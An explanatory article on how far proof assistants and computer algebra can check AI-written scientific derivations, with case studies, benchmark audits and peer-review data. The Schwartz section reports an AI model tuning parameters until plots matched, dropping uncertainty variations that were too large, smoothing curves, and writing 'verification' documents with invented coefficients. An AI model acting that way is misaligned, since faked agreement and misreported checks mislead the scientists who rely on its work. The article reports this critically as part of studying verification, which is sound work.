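# How far formal and symbolic verification can reach into AI-generated scientific derivations

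## What does it mean to check a scientific derivation by machine?

A derivation is a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a scientific result, such as a formula, a bound or a predicted number. Scientists have mostly checked derivations by reading them. Authors go over their algebra again, colleagues look at it, and referees work through the parts that seem doubtful. Two kinds of software can do some of this work. Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas exactly, and proof assistants check, step by step, whether a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions written in a formal language. Mathematicians have had proof assistants since the Automath system of the 1960s, and a small number of physicists have used them for more than a decade.

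Machine checking has become pressing now that language models write long derivations. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) point out in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that an argument generated in minutes may take an expert days to check. (All three favour formal methods, and two have a stake in them, since Sarra works for a company that builds formalization tools and Tooby-Smith started Physlib, a community library of formal physics.) *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in experimental data analysis, where checking a complex analysis written by an AI agent can be as hard as writing it by hand. Whether software can take over this work from experts depends on which parts of a derivation it can check, and a scientific derivation has more parts than one in pure mathematics.

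### From a real system to a predicted number

*Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (US National Academies, 2012) uses a simple example to show all the parts. The problem is to find how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres when the only tower available is 60 metres high.

The lowest level is the real system, which philosophers of science call the target system: this ball, this tower, the air, the Earth. The physicist calculates with a model instead, here a body with a height and a velocity on which only gravity acts. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that there is no air friction, gravity pulls equally hard at every height, and the ball starts exactly at rest. If y is the height at time t, h the starting height and g the acceleration due to gravity, then y″ = −g, with y = h and y′ = 0 at the start, and the claim is that the ball lands at t = √(2h/g). To derive this,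 one integrates twice to get y = h − ½gt², sets y to zero, solves for t and keeps the positive root. With h = 100 metres and g = 9.81 metres per second squared, the predicted time is about 4.5 seconds. For illustration, the National Academies treat g as unknown but between 8 and 12, in which case the formula gives anything from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds until measurements narrow the range.

Most real derivations have a layer of approximation that the falling ball lacks, because the ball's equation has an exact solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, following the philosopher John Norton, uses a pendulum to distinguish idealization from approximation. Treating the bob as a point mass on a weightless string is idealization, because one reasons about an imaginary pendulum that stands in for the real one. Calling the real pendulum's period "roughly two seconds" is approximation,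 because it describes the real pendulum inexactly. Textbooks first idealize the pendulum, then approximate by replacing the sine of the swing angle with the angle itself, which is the first term of the sine's power series. This gives a period of 2π√(L/g) for a string of length L. The ideal pendulum's true period is longer than this by about 0.2 per cent for a swing of 10 degrees to either side, and by 18 per cent for a swing of 90 degrees.

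The two simplifications have to be checked differently. The error from replacing the sine is a mathematical quantity that one can bound without observing a pendulum. The error from ignoring the air depends on the air, so one can analyze it mathematically only after someone has written down a larger model that includes air.

A derivation can go wrong at any layer while the others remain sound. If a basketball is dropped instead of the bowling ball, the algebra is still correct, but the prediction fails because air friction now matters.

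### The tools

A computer algebra system takes a formula and an instruction, such as "integrate" or "solve for t", and returns another formula, keeping values exact. Drexel University's *Sympy* tutorial, on a widely used free system of this kind, starts with the square root of 8. An ordinary numerical function returns 2.8284271247461903, which is only approximate because no finite decimal equals √8, while the symbolic system returns 2√2. Given the equation h − ½gt² = 0 for a ball dropped from height h, the system returns one positive and one negative solution for t, and the user discards the negative one because the ball lands after its release. Particle physicists use a system called FORM for very large expressions, and *FORM Version 5.0* (2026) describes a release that also generates the diagrams from which such calculations start.

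Computer algebra systems compute answers, usually without proving that they are right. Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, contrasts software of this sort, which aims at power and speed and may contain bugs, with proof assistants, which require every step of a calculation to be justified from basic axioms and rules. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are all proof assistants. A proof assistant takes definitions, a statement and a proof, all written in its formal language, and either accepts them or returns an error message. A small core program called the kernel makes this decision by checking only the finished proof, so it makes no difference whether a person, a search program or a language model found it. Rejection is much less informative than acceptance, because it may mean that the claim is false or only that this attempt at a proof has a gap.

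A formal library collects definitions and theorems that contributors have written and software has checked, so new projects can build on them without having to define the real numbers again. Mathlib does this for mathematics in Lean, and Physlib aims to do it for physics. Ordinary text and formulas must still be translated into formal language. In autoformalization, an AI system does this translation, producing formal definitions, statements and sometimes proofs. Translations can be wrong even when the software accepts them, so *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) requires a formal statement to preserve the meaning of its source, a property the paper calls faithfulness.

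All of this also applies outside physics. In *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover*, Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2024) wrote out in Lean the assumptions and derivations of two theories of adsorption (how gas molecules stick to a surface). They did the same for gas laws and the kinematic equations of motion, which include the falling-ball formula.

### A checked proof about kinetic energy

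Krippendorf and colleagues give a complete example that fits on half a page. They want to prove that the kinetic energy of a particle, ½mv², is never negative. First they have to define a particle:

```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The symbol ℝ stands for the real numbers, so a particle here has a mass and a velocity along a line. The last entry holds a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Lean treats proofs as objects that a program can store and pass around, so nobody can construct a `Particle` without supplying the two numbers and that proof.

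Next comes a definition of `kineticEnergy` as one half times the mass times the square of the velocity, and then the theorem:

```
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) : 0 ≤ kineticEnergy p
```

In words, the theorem is that for every particle p, the kinetic energy of p is at least zero. The proof has three steps, each a command called a tactic. The first replaces the name `kineticEnergy` with its formula, so that the goal becomes 0 ≤ ½mv². The second adds the stored proof that the mass is positive to the list of available facts. The third, `positivity`, shows that the product is never negative, because one half and the mass are positive and the square of a real number is never negative. Lean assembles a full proof from these commands, and the kernel checks it. Later proofs can use the theorem without repeating the argument.

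The result covers every mass and velocity that fit the definition, which testing with sample numbers could not do. It also makes explicit an assumption that a physicist would hardly bother to write down. Without the condition on the mass, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof. For example, a mass of −2 and a velocity of 1 give an energy of −1.

The proof does not show that the definition of kinetic energy is correct. Suppose that whoever typed the definition forgot the factor of one half, or squared the mass by mistake. The theorem would still be true, and the same three steps would still prove it, so the kernel would accept it even though the quantity it describes is not kinetic energy.

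Or suppose the definition is right and someone applies it to an electron moving at nine tenths of the speed of light. The formula gives about 0.41mc², where c is the speed of light; special relativity gives about 1.29mc², more than three times as much. The theorem is still valid, and its conclusion holds for the electron, whose energy is not negative, but the definition does not suit a particle moving this fast. Krippendorf and colleagues describe their particle as nonrelativistic in a comment beside the code, but the kernel does not check comments.

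### Proof, meaning and fit

The two kinds of tampering correspond to a distinction that Krippendorf and colleagues draw among three questions:

1. Does the proof establish the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement faithfully express the intended physical argument?
3. Are the assumptions appropriate for the system that someone wants to study?

A proof assistant checks only the proof. It would not catch the forgotten one half, which is a failure of faithfulness, or the fast electron, which is a failure of fit. Even experts can blur this distinction. The abstract of Tooby-Smith (2025), *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics*, describes proof assistants as languages that guarantee the correctness of the definitions and theorems written in them. That is fair for theorems but too strong for definitions, since Lean can check whether a definition is well formed but not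 whether it is the one the author meant. In a later paper with Krippendorf and Sarra, Tooby-Smith is more careful and warns that anyone who relies on a formal result has to go back and look at its definitions.

The two sides of this divide are usually called verification and validation. Verification checks that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Validation assesses whether those definitions and assumptions express the intended science and fit the real system. Krippendorf and colleagues divide validation into a logical part, which checks whether the definitions capture the intended model, and an experimental part, which checks whether the model describes nature.

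The terms "verification" and "validation" come from engineering, where they have a slightly different sense. The National Academies define verification as determining how accurately a computer program solves a model's equations, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the world for its intended use. Both are matters of degree. Engineers verify a program partly by running it on problems with known answers, but passing any number of these tests cannot prove that the program has no errors. A proof assistant either accepts or rejects a proof, and an accepted proof covers every case that satisfies the hypotheses. Formal proof therefore makes verification much stronger than engineers are used to, but it does not similarly strengthen the experimental part of validation. In the bowling-ball example, validation consists of estimating g from drops of 10 to 50 metres, predicting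 the time for a 60-metre drop, and then timing that drop. The prediction and the measurement agree well, but the National Academies admit that it is hard to say formally how much confidence this gives in the prediction for 100 metres.

A machine can take over some of the logical part. One way to test a definition is to prove that it has the properties a physicist would expect, and many formal physics projects require this. For kinetic energy, one might prove that the energy is zero at rest and that its rate of change with velocity is the momentum, mv. Only ½mv² meets both conditions. The version without the one half fails because its rate of change is 2mv, and the version with the squared mass also fails.

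But someone had to decide that momentum is mv and that kinetic energy should be related to it in this way. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, generalize this point with an argument from the philosopher James Fetzer's 1980s work on computer programs. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question. But whether that version matches the informal question is the same problem again. The regress stops only when somebody judges, without further proof, that the formal statement means what the scientist meant in ordinary language.

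The argument seems right that the last step is a judgement rather than a proof. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that a human must make this judgement, but that does not follow, since a language model can also read a definition and give an opinion on it. Anyone who accepts that opinion is still trusting a reader's judgement, which the kernel does not guarantee.

Kallel and El Louadi also measured how much reading remains. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with complete Lean proofs. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the 55.6 kilobytes of statements. Because the kernel checks the proofs, experts have to read only the statements to judge what the theorems mean. But the statements contain 218 definitions that the developers wrote for the purpose instead of taking them from Mathlib, and a specialist has to compare each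 one with its standard meaning to check for errors such as a forgotten one half.

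## What goes wrong in derivations written by AI?

Physicists and mathematicians have now published enough AI-written derivations to show which mistakes a checker has to catch. The fullest record is *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), in which a Harvard particle physicist describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He gave the model only text prompts and edited no files himself. Anthropic, which makes the model, published the account, but Schwartz is blunt about the model's faults.

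### A supervised calculation in particle physics

When electrons and positrons collide, they produce sprays of particles. The C-parameter describes the shape of a spray with a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 for two back-to-back jets and 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most C = 3/4, so the simplest prediction drops abruptly to zero there. The next correction contains logarithms of the distance above 3/4, which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4. Physicists deal with this by resummation, adding up the largest logarithms from every order of the calculation. Schwartz's resummation depends on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into separate factors for the initial hard collision, the jets and the low-energy ("soft") radiation.

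Claude worked through a plan of 102 tasks and had a 20-page draft within three days, with curves that matched a simulation. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots agreed. Later he asked for a standard uncertainty band, made by varying the hard, jet and soft parts of the calculation. Claude left out the hard variations because they were too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

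A worse error was at the start of the paper, where Claude had copied the factorization formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Every later result depended on that formula. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to work out what was wrong. Once he told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations.

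Schwartz also had to tell Claude which cross-checks are standard in his field. Claude ran each one in about five minutes, and each turned up bugs. He had GPT and Gemini check the details too, and took agreement among the three models as a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed terms. The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), compares the predictions with simulated collisions. Its main plot looks similar to the faked one, so the plot's appearance could not show whether the calculation was sound. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI.

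### Results with an independent test

Faults are easier to find when researchers can test an answer without following its derivation. In *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (2026), Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff looked for an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical thread-like relics of the early universe. The radiated power depends on an integral that is awkward to evaluate because its denominator is zero at certain points. GPT-5 Pro had solved a special case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), but the general case remained open.

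Brenner and colleagues combined Google's Gemini Deep Think with a search program. The model wrote a short Python function for each candidate formula, and the program compared the function's values with a precise numerical integration at random settings. The search discarded more than 80 per cent of about 600 candidates for algebra errors or numerical breakdown. Some of the discarded formulas may have been correct but unusable, because the test also rejects formulas that lose precision when a computer evaluates them.

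A researcher gave the six surviving methods to a larger version of the model and asked it to check and simplify them. The larger model found that one method was missing a factor of 4j + 1 in a denominator, where j numbers the terms of a series. The corrected method then helped it turn another method's infinite sum into a finite formula. The paper's abstract describes the problem as solved "autonomously", but the body calls this last stage a handoff between human and AI.

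In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied gluons, the carriers of the strong force, in processes where one gluon spins against its direction of motion and all the others spin along it. Physicists had often presumed that the simplest contribution to such a process is zero. The usual argument relies on choosing a reference vector that makes terms cancel, but that choice is impossible when the momenta line up in a special way, which can happen with complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time directions.

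The general expression for six gluons already has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons in one region, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The physicists, two of whom represent OpenAI, checked the formula by hand against a recursion equivalent to summing all the Feynman diagrams. They also confirmed that it obeys several known identities that are not evident from the formula. The paper's introduction describes these checks but no failed attempts.

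Numerical tests help less when everyone already knows the answer and only the derivation is missing. In the theory of jamming, where a packing of spheres becomes rigid, three exponents a, b and c describe what happens near the transition. Physicists calculated in 2014 that a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787, and saw that the two add up to 1, but they could not prove it. Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, obtained a proof mainly from Claude Opus 4.7, in a conversation of 40 prompts. Its core is the identity

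c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

in which D, N and K are integrals over solutions of the theory's equations. A stability condition already known from the theory gives D = 2N, so the left side is zero. It follows that a + b = 1, but only if K is not zero. Numerical solutions leave no doubt about K, yet proving the point took a separate argument about which solution is the physical one. The two physicists found inconsistencies in an early version, which the model corrected once they pointed them out, and they cut passages that were obscure and unnecessary. The proof takes the scaling equations, the stability condition and the existence of the solution as given.

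*Anomalous current fluctuations in the stochastic XNOR hopping model* (2026) is accompanied by a proof, written largely by AI and presented as an unverified "candidate proof draft". The author checked the derivations in the paper itself, but asked qualified readers to look for mistakes in the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with the company as the only named author. Its models had worked for an average of about three hours on each result. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people were calling the problems solved on the day of release, before mathematicians had a chance to check the solutions.

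Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code. Three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three in 722 is a low rate, but it is best treated as a minimum, because the post appeared only five weeks after the release, too soon for anyone to have read 722 research papers. The papers with Lean code are not guaranteed to be correct either, because in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem.

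### Kinds of error

More examples come from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of physics test questions by a team based mainly at Yale. The team examined 45 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol kept getting wrong. These examples and those from the research projects cover seven kinds of error.

- Algebra and sign slips: the missing 4j + 1 and the sign error in OpenAI's papers belong here. In one audited question, three of four attempts took over an extra minus sign from a published paper, which was correct but calculated a slightly different quantity.
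- Wrong conventions: Claude kept returning to textbook conventions even after Schwartz had made it write down the ones his paper used. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, warn of similar mismatches when AI agents chain together software from different research groups, each with its own units, reference frames and approximations.
- Missing conditions: one question asked whether a system of electrons is superconducting. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the claim in all four attempts, although the question allowed a case in which electrons cannot hop between sites, and such a system cannot superconduct. Physicists made the same kind of mistake when they presumed that the gluon amplitudes always vanish. The general argument is sound, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives it again,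 but it does not cover the special alignment of momenta.
- Invented or adjusted steps: Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas agreed with the ordinary order-by-order calculation. It produced "verification" documents with coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.
- Unjustified approximations: an early draft asserted, without a derivation, that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. When Claude started again from first principles, it found that the increase depends on the square of the momentum perpendicular to the plane of the three jets.
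- Wrong model: the copied factorization formula described a different system. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments land. The rule holds at a single instant, and the fragments can land at different times.
- A correct answer to a different question: one problem asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that count the symmetries of a diagram. All four attempts found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, and then added up their reciprocals. That gives 35/384, where the question wanted 192.

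A proof assistant would catch some of these errors but not others. If someone wrote the derivation in Lean with the right definitions, a sign slip, an invented coefficient or a forgotten special case would leave a step that the kernel rejects. The copied factorization formula is more dangerous, because someone could enter it as an assumption and derive all the later results from it without an invalid step. The kernel would also accept a valid proof that the reciprocals add up to 35/384.

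### Scores on research-level questions

On well-posed questions with a definite answer, such errors are now much rarer than published scores suggest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.6-Sol a score of 32.3 per cent on CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished research-level challenges that physicists wrote to test AI models. Ansari and colleagues had experts repair or remove faulty questions, and then graded the answers again. The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after these changes for CritPt, a benchmark in condensed matter theory (CMT-Benchmark) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions written by experts.

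| Model | CritPt | CMT-Benchmark | Humanity's Last Exam, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3 → 87.5 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 47.3 → 78.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 47.0 → 75.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4 → 66.7 | 61.5 → 84.2 | 47.0 → 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 → 54.6 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 41.0 → 64.9 |

Gemini worked without tools in the Yale tests and the other three models with them, so its lower scores are not a fair comparison.

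Across six benchmarks, the experts examined 308 apparent errors. They traced 194 to a faulty question or reference answer and 95 to the grading program. The other 19 were the model's own. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. In another, the question did not specify which of two electron spin conventions it used, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

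Repairing the questions contributed little to the jump on CritPt, since GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 audited challenges with their original wording. But CritPt's official answers are not public, so the experts derived their own, and they used their own grading procedure. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the original shortfall came from wrong official answers and how much from bad grading.

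High scores on such questions do not carry over to open research. Ansari and colleagues also tested GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had worked on mathematical conjectures. The agents did not fully solve any of the problems.

### Right answers from faulty steps

These scores count only final answers, except on TPBench, a set of 57 problems in cosmology and high-energy theory, which Menzo and colleagues list as grading the reasoning too. A correct final answer can hide errors in a multi-step derivation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 AI-written solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, recording whether the final answer was right and, separately, which step was the first to contain a false claim. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step.

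Most of those steps did little harm. In eight solutions the model repaired the error or made it in an approach it later dropped. Seven errors concerned side remarks, and another seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that happened not to affect the answer. In the remaining two cases the argument itself failed. In one, the task was to count the values in a certain spectrum that lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the non-zero values come in identical pairs, and counted two of them below 14. The two values are different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. With a limit of 11.82, the same argument would have given a wrong count.

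The figure of 24 is approximate because experts often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong, and the lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels. Still, a grader that checks only answers would have passed all of these solutions.

Schwartz's finished paper contains a small example of its own, in the version of 7 January 2026. To show that three particles reach at most C = 3/4, one has to find the maximum of

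C = 6xyz / ((1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)),

where x, y and z are positive and add up to 1. The printed calculation maximizes only the numerator, 6xyz, and ignores the denominator, although the denominator also varies. It finds x = y = z = 1/3, which gives C = 3/4. That is correct, because the full expression has its maximum at the same point, but the calculation does not show it. Comparing the result with the known value of 3/4 would never reveal the gap, and a reader who borrowed the method for a less symmetrical formula could get a wrong maximum.

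## How reliable is informal review?

A careful referee could find the faulty maximum in Schwartz's paper with a few lines of calculus. It is hard to measure how often referees find such errors, because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains. Researchers at medical journals avoided this problem by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the referees reported.

### Planted errors

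In a 1998 trial, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented, on average, on two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three papers to 607 BMJ reviewers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training between papers, which helped very little. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, also concludes that training may improve error detection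 slightly.

These counts probably understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer may stop listing errors after finding enough to reject the paper. One reviewer in a BMJ experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that the paper was so bad that the report listed three fatal flaws and offered more on request. But early stopping cannot fully explain the low counts, because in Schroter's trial the reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. The error caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, which more than 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper mentioned, against fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

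The medical figures do not apply directly to theory papers. The planted errors were faults in study design and reporting, whereas a referee of a derivation can in principle redo every step from what is on the page. But this takes days, and referees seldom do it. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that even at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reviewers rarely check proofs in full. No one seems to have run a planted-error trial with human referees of theory papers.

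No one seems to have measured how often mathematicians or physicists correct their published work either. The nearest thing to an error rate comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), which translated theorems from 50 papers into formal language and used AI models to look for mistakes. In seven papers the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. The audit covered only statements, so it gives no error rate for proofs. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that many mistakes are known only as folklore among experts. A count of published corrections would therefore miss many known errors.

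### The electron's magnetic moment

A famous case from physics shows how a wrong number can get past both referees and experiment. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and Dirac's theory of 1928 gives its strength as exactly one Bohr magneton, the natural unit for it. By 1948 experiments had shown that the true value is about 0.12 per cent higher. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, explains the excess with a series:

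1 + ½(α/π) + C(α/π)² + …

Here α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Julian Schwinger had calculated the first correction, which brings the moment to 1.00116. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published the next coefficient, C. Styer (2012), in *Calculation of the anomalous magnetic moment of the electron*, sets out their result beside the correct one. Karplus and Kroll had

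C = −2687/288 + 125π²/36 − 9π² ln 2 + 28ζ(3) ≈ −2.973,

and the correct value is

C = 197/144 + π²/12 − ½π² ln 2 + ¾ζ(3) ≈ −0.328,

where ζ(3) is a constant, about 1.202. The coefficient was wrong by a factor of nine, but it multiplies such a small number that the predicted moment changes only in the fifth decimal place, from 1.0011454 to 1.0011596.

At first the measurements seemed to confirm the wrong value. Kusch, who shared a Nobel Prize for measuring the moment, recalls in *The Electron Dipole Moment* (1966) that his group's data, combined with a measurement by Gardner and Purcell, gave 1.001146 ± 0.000012. He calls the agreement with Karplus and Kroll "really splendid", and at the time he concluded that Gardner and Purcell had greatly overestimated their uncertainty. But the correct prediction lies just outside that error range. The measurement was barely precise enough to distinguish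 the two values of C, so it was weak evidence for either.

In 1956 Peter Franken and Sidney Liebes repeated the Gardner-Purcell experiment and obtained 1.001168 ± 0.000005. Karplus and Kroll's prediction differed from this value by more than four times the experimental uncertainty. Consa (2020), in *The Unpublished Feynman Diagram IIc*, reconstructs what followed. Consa uses the episode to attack quantum electrodynamics as a whole. Later measurements do not support that attack, but the paper is useful for its long quotations from the original papers.

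Two people found the error in different ways. Schwinger had a student, Charles Sommerfield, redo the calculation with a method that did not use Feynman diagrams, the pictures physicists use to organize the terms. Sommerfield got −0.328. André Petermann went back to the original calculation, which came down to five diagrams. Karplus and Kroll had published the details for only two of them, because the other three were too long to print. Petermann worked out rigorous bounds for each diagram. Four of the published values fell within their bounds. The fifth was −3.178, but Petermann's bounds for it were −1.02 ± 0.53, which he later tightened to −0.60 ± 0.11. An exact calculation then gave −0.564 for that diagram. It also showed that one of the other four values was wrong by about 0.03, which was too small an error to put it outside its bounds. Kroll and collaborators also recalculated the result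 and agreed.

Kroll blamed the errors on arithmetic in an interview that Styer quotes, and admitted, "We had some internal checks but not nearly enough." Referees had passed Karplus and Kroll's paper, which also told readers that two independent calculations supported the result. Richard Feynman later explained the failure by saying that two groups had compared notes near the end and resolved their differences, so they were no longer independent. Styer corrects part of this account, since the "groups" were just Karplus and Kroll, colleagues at the same institute. Physicists also long accepted a wrong sign in one part of the muon's magnetic moment, until a group in Marseille found the mistake, as Physics Today acknowledged.

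### What experts check instead of every line

Petermann's bounds are a good example of how experts review a long calculation. Reviewers look for conditions that any correct answer must meet and that are much easier to test than the full derivation. For the falling ball, the formula t = √(2h/g) must have units of time, shrink to zero as the height does, and give a longer fall where gravity is weaker. A formula with the fraction upside down would fail all three tests, but √(h/g), which is missing the factor of 2, would pass them all. Symmetries provide the same kind of test, and the physicists who checked GPT-5.2 Pro's gluon formula relied partly on identities that every correct formula must obey.

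Finding a missing factor of 2 takes an independent recalculation or an experiment. An experiment tests the algebra and the physical assumptions together. By 1963, a measurement on free electrons was precise enough for physicists to calculate the coefficient C from it. Kusch reports a value of −0.327 ± 0.005, which agrees with Sommerfield and Petermann and rules out −2.973.

Experts also have a sense of which assumptions an argument needs. In the essay on scepticism in Proofs and Prompts, Friedman recalls describing a research problem to a well-known mathematician, who identified the necessary hypotheses in one conversation. Friedman and an adviser had needed several months to find them. Friedman adopts the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, who resists the conclusion until the argument compels belief. A human sceptic can object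 to the definitions and assumptions as well as the inferences.

### AI systems as reviewers

Language models now do much of this reading. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, and found some counterexamples to stated theorems. One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in which a proof described certain maps incorrectly, although the theorem still seems to hold. A co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

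Planting known errors in papers can show how many a reviewer misses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The mathematical errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose two sides have different units. The team tested twelve systems, including its own, Skepthical, which checks equations with computer algebra and numbers with short programs. The table gives the percentage of errors that some of the systems found. A "short" prompt is a single sentence asking for a referee report, and a "long" one contains detailed instructions.

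| System | Mathematical errors, astrophysics | Mathematical errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 73.8 | 77.8 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 75.6 | 91.1 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 32.5 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 55.0 | 77.8 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 2.4 | 11.1 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
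| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 45.2 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Skepthical | 73.8 | 77.8 | 70.6 | 76.7 |

The best systems did much better than the BMJ's reviewers, although the two sets of errors are too different for a direct comparison. Computer algebra gave Skepthical no advantage over GPT-5.5 on mathematical errors, but Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, improved its score for mathematical errors in astrophysics from 55.0 to 71.4 per cent when it could write and run its own scripts. All these models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

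Google's tool does well on naturally occurring errors. Jayaram and colleagues, who built it, tested it on 29 faulty equations and proofs from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, all of which had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of the errors. The tool, which splits a paper into segments and spends more computing time on the harder ones, found 89.7 per cent. In a paper on Banach spaces, it constructed a counterexample to a claim that Gemini had accepted in the single request. The errors were already public, however, and the tool can search the web, so some of its success may come from information about the papers rather than from checking them.

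Omissions are harder to find than mistakes in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. A counterexample can sometimes expose a missing condition in a theorem, but not a missing disclosure in a psychology paper.

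### False alarms and missed errors

A reviewer that flags everything would find every error, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran the systems on unaltered papers, fewer than one flag in ten was judged false for most systems. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30 per cent judged false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning across the leading systems. The team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge these flags, so the figures depend on that module's accuracy and may favour Skepthical. Among authors who tried Google's tool before submitting papers, 55.8 per cent of the 124 who answered a survey at STOC found its comments mostly or entirely factual, as did 64.8 per cent of the 733 at the machine learning conference ICML. In the STOC group, 11.6 per cent said it had found a gap in their theory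 that took more than an hour to fix, compared with 35.4 per cent in the ICML group.

Other studies found that errors flagged by AI were more often real. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts examined 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and reported a missing case that the statement did not require.

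Part of the difference may lie in how common errors are. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests models on medical physics calculations. The five best, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, caught at least 96.7 per cent of planted errors and raised false alarms on at most 4 per cent of correct calculations. If a checker with exactly those rates reviewed 10,000 calculations, of which 100 were wrong, it would catch about 97 errors and flag 396 correct calculations, so only about one alarm in five would be real. If half of the calculations were wrong, about 96 per cent of the alarms would be real. Most of the planted errors were also large, and so easier to catch than subtle ones.

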